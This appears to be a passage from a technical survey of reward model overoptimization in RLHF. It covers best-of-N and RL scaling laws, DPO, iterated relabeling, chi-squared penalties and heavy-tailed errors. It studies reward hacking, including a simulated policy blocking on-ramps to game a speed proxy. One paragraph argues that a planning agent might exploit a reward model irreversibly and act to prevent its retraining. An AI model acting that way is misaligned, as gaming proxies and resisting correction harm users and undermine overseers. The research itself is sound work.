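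The constants α and β differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. A larger α makes the true reward rise faster, and a larger β makes the decline start sooner. The second curve is infinitely steep at d = 0, so it probably does not hold very close to that point.

For best-of-N, the KL divergence follows from N alone. Let u be the fraction of the reference policy's responses that score lower than the chosen one. The best of N draws has density N · u^(N−1) at u, where a single draw has density 1, and the average of log u is −1/N. Hence

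KL = log N + (N − 1) · (−1/N) = log N − (N − 1)/N.

The KL divergence between best-of-N sampling and the initial policy is about 5.9 nats for N = 1,000 and 10 nats for N = 60,000, so drawing sixty times as many responses adds only about 4 nats.

The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, it peaks at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats and an N of about 150. The gain returns to zero at d = 4, which is 16 nats and an N of about 24 million. In general, the gain returns to zero at four times the KL divergence of the peak for best-of-N, and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

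Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula when they had data only up to N = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to N = 60,000, and the formula predicted the gold scores well. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N both to reach its peak and to decline from it. Many changes to a policy, such as choosing a different synonym, add to the divergence without affecting either score. The same divergence can therefore reflect different amounts of optimization in different methods. The two methods look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score instead, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

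### Changes in proxy, data and policy

Larger proxies gave higher peaks and weaker declines when the policy and the 90,000 comparisons stayed the same. For reinforcement learning, the same α fit proxies of every size, while β fell roughly logarithmically with the number of parameters.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of all sizes did little better than chance (a loss of log 2, or 0.693). One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, four passes over them gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. The extra passes did not raise the gold score, so the proxies lacked data rather than training time. There was weak evidence that two proxies with the same test loss withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size and amount of data.

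Policy size had little effect on overoptimization, though Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes. The policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization. But both policies' gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

Gao and colleagues also tested a KL penalty during reinforcement learning. Like stopping the training early, the penalty made the policy stop moving away from the reference policy sooner. At any given divergence, it raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged, which widened the gap between them. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, instead states that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimization at a given divergence,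 but cites no experiment for this.

### A law for the number of comparisons

The effect of data on the curves was too irregular for Gao and colleagues to fit a clean law. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple selection problem. There is a fixed collection of responses, and the true reward of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response a possible answer with probability p. Annotators compare M pairs of responses before they know the prompt. A policy then uses the results to choose an answer, with a KL divergence of at most K from a reference policy that knows nothing about the rewards. The average gain in true reward satisfies

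gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from the data exists because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and on average at most 2pM of these are possible answers to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so the expected reward from one is only the average. The best of m draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 · log m) above the mean, which gives nearly the same expression. The limit from the KL budget has the same form because taking the best of N draws uses about log N nats. Aouad and colleagues construct a dataset and a proxy that reach the bound to within a constant factor, even if the annotators' choices are noisy.

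They conclude that the budget K should grow like log(pM). A smaller budget would leave some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. If p is 0.01, the data limit is about 5.3 nats for 10,000 comparisons and 9.9 nats for a million. For best-of-N, whose KL divergence is close to log N − 1, N can therefore grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. But a hundred times as much data raises the bound on the gain only from 3.3σ to 4.5σ. Nobody knows p for a real system, so this rule can guide how to increase the budget as data grows, but not how to set the initial budget.

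To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A 4-billion-parameter language model wrote the responses, and the number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they tried values of N up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3 percent for a line in √M and 57.1 percent for a line in M. A line in log M explained almost as much, 99.0 percent, and only the larger proxies gave statistically significant evidence against it.

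The law also held when they replaced best-of-N with an idealized form of KL-penalized reinforcement learning, which reweights sampled responses by the exponential of their proxy scores. In another test, they drew the labels at random according to the Bradley-Terry model, which changed 33.6 percent of them. The law then fit slightly less well, explaining about 95 to 96 percent of the variation. They have not yet tested it with human labels or with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

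The fits concern the height of the peak, so they support the advice about K only indirectly. They also don't explain the decline. In the selection problem, if the proxy equals the expected reward given the comparisons, a larger KL budget may not help, but it can't reduce the true reward on average. A decline requires a proxy that overrates some responses. A network can overrate responses by generalizing wrongly from compared responses to others, but the selection problem has nothing to generalize because its rewards are independent.

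### The same decline without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which the lineworld example used. Solving that formula for the reward r, with a penalty of strength λ, gives

r(y) = λ · log(π(y)/μ(y)) + a constant that depends only on the prompt.

DPO replaces the reward model's score in the Bradley-Terry loss with this expression, and the constant cancels. The policy therefore contains an implicit reward model, and no separate optimizer searches it for high scores.

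Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, nevertheless found the same rise and fall. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with seven penalty strengths each, and asked GPT-4 to compare the summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, the models' win rate rose and then fell. With weak penalties, models often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest model declined almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with one method, IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the two responses.

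The 2022 reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the best-of-N form, fitted about as well, so the data don't show which formula is correct. After controlling for model size, the implicit reward model's accuracy on comparisons did not predict how good the policy was.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss, which depends only on the recorded responses. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy, and the data contain one comparison that favors the first over the second and one that favors the second over the first. The loss is then lowest whenever the policy gives these two equal probability, whether that is 50 percent each or 1 percent each with 98 percent on the unrecorded third response. In a small artificial task with a single recorded comparison,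 DPO and the related methods shifted probability to unrecorded sequences during training, while both recorded ones became less likely. Similarly, Q-learning can assign an arbitrary value to an unseen action. In both cases, the training objective does not determine how missing actions are treated, so their treatment depends on the starting point and on how the network generalizes.

The implicit reward model also seems to generalize worse than an ordinary one. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both on the same comparisons. The ordinary model was more accurate in 52 percent of the experiments on familiar data and in over 90 percent of those on data from other sources. The implicit model's accuracy was lower by 3 percentage points on average and by 7 at most.

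### Critics and reward models compared

Offline Q-learning and the gold model experiments both search a learned estimate for high values, but their errors arise in different ways and have different remedies.

| | Critic in offline Q-learning | Reward model in RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Recorded steps with observed rewards | Compared responses, usually from the reference policy |
| Optimizer | A search for the best action inside every training target, and again when the policy acts | Reinforcement learning or best-of-N, once the reward model is finished |
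| Source of error | Missing data, few outcomes per action, errors passed on from later states | Missing data, noisy labels, labels that reward the wrong thing |
| Bootstrapping | Yes | No, if each response gets one score |
| Fresh labels | None during training | Possible, if people compare the policy's new responses |

Bootstrapping lets a critic's errors accumulate from state to state, but a reward model that overrates a response by 1 is wrong by 1, however long the training lasts. The optimizer only makes the policy give such responses more often. This may help explain why the gold score declines smoothly over many nats, while the critics' estimates on Hopper diverged. PPO does train a network to estimate future reward, but on responses that the current policy has just written. This training can correct the network's errors in predicting the reward model's scores, but not errors in the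 scores themselves.

More comparisons helped steadily in the gold model experiments, whereas ten times as many expert demonstrations did not help in HalfCheetah. A likely reason is that a language model's random samples are more varied than an expert's movements, so a larger sample includes more of the unusual responses that an optimizer would find.

Best-of-N samples every candidate from the reference policy, so it never leaves that policy's support, but it can still give the proxy unfamiliar inputs. The training data contain only a few responses per prompt, so they rarely include one as extreme as the best of 1,000. For the density N · u^(N−1), the coverage coefficient is N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2, which gives about 500 for N = 1,000 and 30,000 for N = 60,000.

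### Labeling the policy's new responses

Developers can pause the optimization, ask people to compare the policy's latest responses, and train a new reward model before they continue. Offline reinforcement learning excludes this kind of correction by definition. In the "concurrent" Hopper experiment, this correction was the difference between the agent that worked and the one that failed.

Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their own curve. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same, the total gain is

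R = d · (α − β · log d + β · log k),

which is β · d · log k more than in a single round. Under these assumptions every round can repeat the full gain of the first, so four rounds could reach a peak four times as high. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of iterated RLHF with a policy of 410 million parameters, proxies of 70 and 160 million, and a gold model of 7 billion. Relabeling greatly reduced overoptimization. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, but after four rounds it stayed positive even at high divergences. The gains leveled off after three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained in the fourth in every variant. Within each round, the policy again moved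 away from the responses that the latest labels covered, and the gap between proxy and gold scores widened.

Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, and starting each round of optimization from the original policy was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy instead, it could not recover from overoptimization in the early rounds, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Its responses had become less varied, which leaves annotators with little to compare. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the same danger, that feedback can hardly correct a reward model's errors once the policy has stopped producing diverse alternatives.

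Relabeling also corrects an error only after the policy has acted on it, a weakness that these experiments could not reveal. For a chatbot in training this is usually acceptable, because annotators can read a bad answer before it harms anyone. But an agent that plans ahead could find a way to get a very high score from the reward model without trying it first. If carrying out the plan caused immediate and irreversible harm, the new label would come too late. Such an agent might also predict that people will retrain the reward model, and try to prevent this because its plans would score lower afterwards. This argument assumes that the agent aims at a high score and can plan well enough to get it, and no experiment described here tests either assumption. Gao and colleagues note that their own models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that their scaling laws may not hold for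 models that can.

### Extrapolation error or noise

In the gold model experiments, no labels rewarded the wrong thing, because the gold model's preferences are correct by definition. The labels also contained no random mistakes, so the decline can occur without label noise. However, a proxy trained on limited data makes errors that may look random from one response to the next, and these errors could act like noise.

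Whether such noise can cause a decline depends on its distribution. Suppose the proxy score is the sum of the true reward and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. A response whose proxy score is 4 points above average then has an expected true reward 2 points above average. Half of the apparent gain is false, but a higher proxy score still means a higher expected true reward. Gao and colleagues therefore attributed the decline, and the constant β, mainly to responses unlike the training data. In their example, a proxy learns that longer answers are better and keeps rewarding length where it no longer helps.

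That inference is weaker than it seems, because other kinds of noise do produce a decline. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that if the true reward is bounded, independent normal errors never make best-of-N worse as N grows. If very large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution, the highest scores eventually reflect only error, and the true reward returns to that of a random response. Normal errors can push the true reward below that level if they are larger for bad responses than for good ones. In one simulation with a decline of this kind, the proxy still ranked 83 percent of pairs correctly.

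*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates when this happens for questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose the proxy's scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for right answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.3 for wrong answers. The highest score among N wrong answers then catches up with the highest among N right ones when √(2 · log N) = 1/0.3, or at an N of about 260. The larger spread for wrong answers could come from extrapolation, because strange and bad answers are often rare in the training data. The shape of a curve therefore cannot identify the cause of the decline, and experiments that change one thing at a time are more informative.

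Some of these experiments change the labels. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) describes a system in which language models imitate human annotators. Policies became overoptimized when trained on human labels, and also when trained on labels from 13 different simulated annotators with a quarter of the choices flipped at random. Performance did not decline with labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, which agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other but was far more consistent. Noise can thus determine whether a decline appears within the range that developers test. The GPT-4 labels also differed in coming from the same model that judged the final policies in that comparison.

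Other experiments keep the labels but change how much each one counts. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama retrain the reward model on the old comparisons during optimization. They weight each comparison by how much more likely the current policy is than the reference policy to generate its two responses. If each response has become 10 times as likely, the comparison counts 100 times as much. This improved the final policy in summarization and chatbot tasks. Weighting adds no information and usually makes an estimate noisier, so the improvement is evidence for distribution shift. Ackermann and colleagues argue that if a reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, training it on the reference policy's responses favors accuracy on those responses over the new policy's, even with unlimited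 data. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), adapting the reward model to the current policy's responses during training also raised the true reward. But weighting cannot help where the dataset contains no similar response, and the guarantee Ackermann and colleagues prove weakens as the largest weight grows.

In one variant of the relabeling experiments, Wolf and colleagues trained each new reward model only on the latest comparisons, so it had no more data than the first one. This still prevented the collapse at high KL divergence, which suggests that where the labels lie matters, not just how many there are. Lambert describes a related test from 2022, in which researchers split a preference dataset in half and trained a reward model on each half. After about 150,000 training samples, a policy's further gains on one reward model no longer carried over to the other.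 A bias that all the annotators shared would have raised both scores, so the gap must come from errors specific to one half of the data, which could be due to missing data or noise.

Gui and colleagues also found a failure that depended on the format of the reward model's input. They gave four reward models the same 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When one of the models saw the answers without the questions, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and had fallen by 6 percentage points at N = 256. When they hid the question but kept the usual question-and-answer format, accuracy did not decline significantly. Both inputs lacked the same information, so the unfamiliar format is the more likely cause of the decline.

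Declines of this kind may be uncommon in ordinary use of best-of-N. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model on PPE, whose tasks include mathematics, science questions and programming. Clear failures were rare, and all were in code generation. But PPE has only 32 responses per prompt, and a score that rises up to N = 32 is no evidence about N = 1,000, where the choice depends on a much smaller fraction of the responses.

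## KL and chi-squared penalties in preference training

In the gold model experiments, a KL penalty acted much like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved but did not make the proxy more accurate. For this reason, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last resort. The paper adds that some recent large-scale training runs succeed without it, including one that used rule-based rewards instead of a learned reward model. Developers who use a penalty can choose its mathematical form, which determines how much probability a rare, overrated response can gain.

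### Exponential and linear reweighting

With a KL penalty of strength β, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/μ(y)),

where r is the proxy score and μ is the reference policy. At the best policy, moving a tiny amount of probability from one response to another cannot change this total. The marginal value of probability on a response, r(y) − β · log(π(y)/μ(y)) − β, must therefore be the same for every response. Solving for π gives

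π(y) = μ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

The chi-squared divergence is the average, under the reference policy, of the squared difference between π/μ and 1. It equals C(π) − 1, where C(π) is the coverage coefficient, so a chi-squared penalty is simply a charge of β · C(π). The marginal value of probability on a response is now r(y) − 2β · π(y)/μ(y). Setting it equal for all responses gives

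π(y) = μ(y) · [1 + (r(y) − r̄)/(2β)],

where r̄ is the reference policy's average proxy score. If the bracket would be negative for some responses, they get a probability of zero and the rest share what remains, still in proportion to μ times a linear function of the score.

In the 10,000-response example, the bad response has a proxy score of 1 and each of the others has 0.5. With β = 0.05, the KL formula multiplies the bad response's odds against any other response by exp(0.5/0.05), or about 22,000, so the policy produces it about 69 percent of the time. The chi-squared formula multiplies the bad response's probability by only 1 + 0.5/0.1 = 6, raising it to 0.06 percent.

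The difference arises because the chi-squared penalty grows much faster than the KL penalty as a policy concentrates on a rare response. A policy that always gives the bad response has a KL divergence of log 10,000, or 9.2 nats, so its KL penalty is 0.46, less than the 0.5 points of proxy score it gains. Its coverage coefficient is 10,000, so its chi-squared penalty is 500.

Equal values of β are not strictly comparable, because β multiplies a different quantity in each penalty. A fairer test chooses each β so that both penalties allow the same amount of useful selection. Suppose half of the ordinary responses are worth 0.55 and half 0.45, and the proxy scores them correctly. With a chi-squared penalty at β = 0.05, the policy favors the better half by three to one. A KL penalty produces the same ratio at β of about 0.09. The policy then gives the bad response 2.1 percent of the time, still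 more than 30 times as often as under the chi-squared penalty.

The coverage bound explains why the chi-squared penalty amounts to pessimism. The average error under π is at most √(C(π) · M), where M is the proxy's mean squared error under the reference policy, and for any positive β

√(C(π) · M) ≤ β · C(π) + M/(4β).

For any policy, the proxy score minus the penalty can therefore exceed the true reward by at most M/(4β), which is 0.0005 in the example. Conservative Q-learning relies on the same coefficient when it lowers a critic's estimates. The KL penalty does not guarantee this bound. A policy that gives the bad response half the time has a proxy score of 0.75, and about 0.55 after the KL penalty, but a true reward of 0.25.

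The chi-squared penalty also holds back rare responses that are good. If the rare response had really been worth 1, the chi-squared policy would still give it only 0.06 percent of the time, because the formula uses the score whether or not it is correct. The penalty also doesn't help much with in-support error. In the variant where 1,000 of the responses flatter the user, the chi-squared policy raises their share from 10 to 55 percent and lowers the true reward from 0.45 to about 0.23. With the KL penalty, their share exceeds 99.9 percent.

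Developers can also weaken a KL penalty without changing β by resetting the reference policy to the current policy partway through training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds of training with such resets multiply the exponentials, so the result equals one round with strength β/k. In the example, one round at 0.1 gives the bad response a probability of 1.5 percent, and a second raises it to 69 percent. In experiments, however, the true reward was significantly higher with resets than with a lower β, even though the proxy rewards matched as predicted. The formula describes only where training would end, and the path it takes evidently matters too.

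### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, build the chi-squared penalty into DPO, whose implicit reward for a response is β · log z, where z is the ratio π(y)/μ(y). Chi-squared preference optimization adds z itself, so the loss for one comparison becomes

−log σ(β · φ(z_w) − β · φ(z_l)), where φ(z) = z + log z,

and z_w and z_l are the ratios for the preferred response and the other one. The method also clips the difference between the two implicit rewards to a fixed range.

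The new term comes from the chi-squared penalty, and the logarithm comes from a KL penalty. The method keeps the KL penalty because it makes every probability positive. With a chi-squared penalty alone, the best policy can give zero probability to several responses with different rewards, and no formula could then recover those rewards from the probabilities.

The change reduces how far the policy must move to fit a given preference. Suppose the comparisons imply that a rare response has a reward 0.5 higher than a second response, whose probability stays the same as under the reference policy. With β = 0.05, DPO fits this by making the rare response 22,000 times as likely as under the reference policy. The modified loss makes it only about 8.8 times as likely. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) derives a version of its own method with the same combined penalty.

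The main theorem compares the trained policy with any other policy π*. With a suitable β, and with high probability, the trained policy's true reward falls short of that of π* by at most a constant times

V · e^(2R) · √(C(π*) · log(|Π|/δ) / n).

Here n is the number of comparisons, R is the largest possible reward, V limits the differences between implicit rewards, |Π| is the number of policies the learner can represent, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The only coverage coefficient in the bound is the one for π*, as in the pessimistic guarantee of Lee and colleagues. The corresponding bound for DPO depends on the worst-covered policy in the class.

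The guarantee has several limits. It assumes that annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry model and the true reward, so it does not cover annotators who reward flattery. The factor e^(2R) is about 7 when R is 1 but 22,000 when R is 5. It arises because annotators nearly always choose a response that is far better, so their choices reveal little about how much better it is. The ideal β depends on quantities that the learner does not know, and if β is chosen without them, the bound grows in proportion to C(π*) instead of its square root.

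Huang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can have a guarantee of this kind if preferences don't follow from scores, for example if people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A response then has no score of its own, only a probability of being preferred to each alternative, and the data may not include the alternative that beats it.

They illustrate the difference from DPO with a prompt that has four possible responses. The reference policy gives a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives two rare responses with probability 1/(2n) each, and otherwise gives a fourth response, worth 0. One rare response is worth 1 and the other 0, but the learner doesn't know which. With n = 100, neither rare response appears in about 13 percent of datasets. The two hypotheses about which is better then fit the data equally well, so the learner may settle on the wrong hypothesis.

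With β = 0.1, the DPO policy that follows from the wrong hypothesis gives the worthless rare response 60 percent of the time. The policy's true reward is 0.20, below the reference policy's 0.26. With the same β and hypothesis, the chi-squared policy gives that response 3 percent of the time and has a true reward of 0.47. Tuning β raises DPO's true reward to at most 0.42, at a β of about 0.22.

The example also reproduces Rafailov and colleagues' observation that DPO can make responses in the training data less likely. The data contain the safe response, but DPO lowers its probability from 50 to 40 percent, while the chi-squared method raises it to 93 percent.

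To test the method on language, Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4o compared its summaries with a baseline, and the win rates are averages over three training runs.

| β | Passes through the data | Chi-squared method | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
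| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The difference between the two methods is within measurement error at the usual DPO setting of β = 0.05 and one pass. The chi-squared method is much less sensitive to long training and weak penalties, which matters to developers who cannot measure the true reward and so may pick bad settings. But part of this advantage comes from a stronger penalty, since at equal β the chi-squared policy stayed much closer to the reference policy. The experiment doesn't establish that the method outperforms a well-tuned DPO.

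### The dispute over a supervised loss

A simpler remedy is to add a supervised fine-tuning loss to the DPO loss. This is the same loss developers use to train a model on demonstrations, and here it rewards the policy for imitating the preferred responses. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) claim in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* that the added term provides pessimism.

The DPO loss alone does not determine how much probability an unrecorded response receives. In an example with a single comparison, adding the extra loss makes that probability zero, because the extra loss is lowest when the policy always gives the preferred response.

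The theoretical argument starts from a game in which a learner picks a policy and an adversary picks a reward model. The adversary minimizes a weighted sum of the policy's advantage over a baseline policy and the reward model's loss on the comparisons. It can therefore give low scores to responses that the data barely cover, but contradicting the data increases the loss. The learner looks for the policy that does best against this adversary. Liu and colleagues prove that this policy's shortfall relative to a policy well covered by the data shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

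A language model cannot easily play this game, so they reverse its order. The adversary now picks the reward model first, and the learner responds with the KL-optimal policy, for which a formula exists. Substituting that formula turns the whole problem into

DPO loss + ηβ · average of −log π(y) over the baseline policy's responses,

where η is the weight of the policy's advantage in the game. If the baseline consists of the preferred responses in the dataset, the second term is exactly the supervised loss.

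Reversing the order is valid only if the class of possible reward models contains, for any mixture of two of its members, a single model that is at least as good for the adversary under every policy. A class that contains every average of its members meets this condition. Neural networks of a fixed size generally don't, because averaging two networks' outputs may require a larger network.

Huang and colleagues reply that the method can fail without this condition. Their counterexample extends the four-response problem to two prompts. When the rare responses are missing from the data, both hypotheses fit the comparisons equally well. Each recorded response also has the same probability under both resulting policies, so the supervised loss cannot distinguish them either. If the learner settles on the wrong hypothesis, a small β causes a shortfall in reward that no amount of data removes. With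 a large β, the shortfall shrinks no faster than 1/log n. At that rate, raising n from 10,000 to a million reduces it by only a third, while the chi-squared method's 1/√n rate would reduce it by nine tenths.

A third reward model, the average of the two hypotheses, would solve the problem. It would score both rare responses at 0.5 and do better on the training objective, and the resulting policy would not favor either response. The counterexample excludes it by allowing only two reward models. Large networks can represent far more functions, so they may come close to satisfying the condition in practice, but neither paper measures this.

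The experimental evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Liu and colleagues trained two series of models with about 7 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, the version with the supervised loss beat plain DPO in 56 percent of comparisons in one series and 54 percent in the other. Each figure is based on 150 examples, so its standard error is about 4 points. The supervised loss also made the probability of preferred responses fall less, but it directly raises that probability, so it would have this effect whether or not it provided pessimism. Huang and colleagues compared their method only with plain DPO, not with the combined loss.

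### Penalties on visited states

A chatbot that answers once acts in a single step. An agent that takes many steps also influences which states it will face, and a penalty on its choice of actions can fail to capture this influence. If an agent departs from the reference policy in only 1 percent of its decisions, but each departure leads to a state it cannot leave, it has a 63 percent chance of entering such a state within 100 steps.

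Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore apply the chi-squared penalty to the states and actions that a policy visits, with later steps discounted. They assume that the proxy has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward in the situations that the reference policy visits. If C is the coverage coefficient over visited states and actions, and each gain is in standard deviations under the reference policy, they prove that

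true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · (C − 1))].

For a correlation of 0.8, a policy that gains 1 in proxy reward with C = 2 must gain at least 0.5 in true reward. If the same proxy gain requires C = 5, the bound is −0.25, so the policy may be worse than the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can support such a bound in general.

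Computing the coefficient directly would require the probability of reaching every state, so the method trains a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the new policy's states from the reference policy's. The discriminator's output estimates the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities of reaching a given state. At each step, training subtracts a penalty based on this estimate from the proxy reward.

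They tested the method in simulations with known true rewards. In the glucose simulation, a policy gives insulin to diabetes patients, and the proxy puts too much weight on insulin's cost. In the traffic simulation, a few automated cars influence many human drivers, and the proxy is average speed instead of commuting time. The pandemic simulation controls lockdowns with a proxy that omits their political downsides. For the chatbot, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one supplies the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best strength for each type of penalty.

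| Policy | Glucose (thousands) | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 | −2.28 | −12.26 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −599.0 | −57.38 | −29.57 | 9.16 |
| KL, actions | −73.4 | −1.33 | −12.20 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −74.8 | −1.29 | −12.29 | 16.94 |
| KL, visited states and actions | −48.9 | −1.25 | −11.73 | – |
| Chi-squared, visited states and actions | −47.6 | −1.15 | −11.17 | – |

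In the glucose simulation, the penalties on actions did not improve on the reference policy. A slightly lower dose in each state barely changes the action probabilities, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Replacing KL with chi-squared made much less difference than including the visited states in the penalty. In the chatbot experiment, the gap between KL and chi-squared was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. The last two rows have no chatbot results because penalizing actions and penalizing visited states are equivalent for a policy that acts once. Laidlaw and colleagues expect this to change as developers train language models over long conversations and with tools. They also used the true reward to choose the best strength for each penalty, which a developer could not do.

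They call the resemblance to offline reinforcement learning superficial, because their problem is a wrong reward rather than missing data. In the traffic simulation, the policy learned to raise the average speed by using automated cars to block the on-ramps, so that cars already on the highway moved freely. The designers wrote the proxy by hand, so the error did not come from a network extrapolating from data. The remedy still works because the coverage bound does not depend on the cause of an error. Human drivers hardly ever block an on-ramp for long, so the proxy's worst errors are in states the reference policy rarely visits. If a proxy were wrong about ordinary driving, its correlation with the true reward would be low, and the theorem would guarantee little.

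### Heavy-tailed errors

In the 10,000-response example, no proxy score exceeds 1. If scores have no upper limit, the KL penalty can fail even when the policy stays close to the reference policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for heavy-tailed scores, where the probability of a score above t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. For any such distribution, any target M and any positive ε, some policy has an average proxy score above M and a KL divergence from the reference policy below ε.

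Suppose the reference policy's chance of a score above t is 1/t³. A new policy is the same, except that it gives responses scoring above t with probability 10/t. This adds at least about 10 points to the average score, however large t is. The KL divergence is 0.15 nats for t = 1,000 and only 0.0024 for t = 100,000. As t grows, the policy's errors become rarer but more extreme. If the reference policy's chance of a score above t were instead e^(−t), which is not heavy-tailed, the KL divergence would be about 10 nats for any large t.

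Suppose also that the true reward is not heavy-tailed, so the extreme proxy scores come from errors. A policy that almost always imitates the reference policy then earns about the same true reward as the reference, but its proxy score can be arbitrarily high. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure stops being good when people make it a target.

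In the example, the chi-squared penalty grows while the KL divergence vanishes, because the coverage coefficient C(π) rises from about 100,000 at t = 1,000 to 10 million at t = 100,000. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the gain in average proxy score is at most √((C(π) − 1) · S), where S is the variance of the score under the reference policy. If this variance is finite, a small chi-squared divergence allows only a small gain. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves a similar limit for a family of penalties that includes chi-squared, under its own condition on the tails. Limiting the proxy gain does not, however, ensure that the true reward rises.

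Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit. Without independence, this can fail even when the error averages zero at every level of true reward. In one of their examples, only mediocre responses have any error, so selecting for ever higher proxy scores picks mediocre responses with large errors, and the true reward returns to average.

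To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed, except for the larger model's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with very high scores. The best one scored only about 1.9 points above the chat model's average, and the chat model was extremely unlikely to produce it. Producing it 1 percent of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average proxy score by about 0.02.

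Catastrophic Goodhart therefore looks unlikely for these two reward models, though the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and light-tailed scores do not guarantee light-tailed errors. The theorem proves only that the harmful policies exist, not that training would find them. Developers can also rule out these policies by capping the score. The declines in the gold model experiments need another explanation, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in those experiments depended on the true reward.

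### More hacking after conservative training

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a strong penalty early in training can do harm later. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three penalty strengths, β = 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38, then trained each version further on school mathematics problems. In this second stage, the proxy was the average score of three reward models, and the true reward was the share of correct final answers.

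They measure damage by dividing the proxy and true rewards by the size of their respective starting values, then adding up the gap between them over training, counting only the periods when it is positive. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, with the most conservative version doing worst. Their explanation is that a strong penalty makes the policy's responses less varied, the reward models disagree more about such responses, and further training exploits the disagreement.

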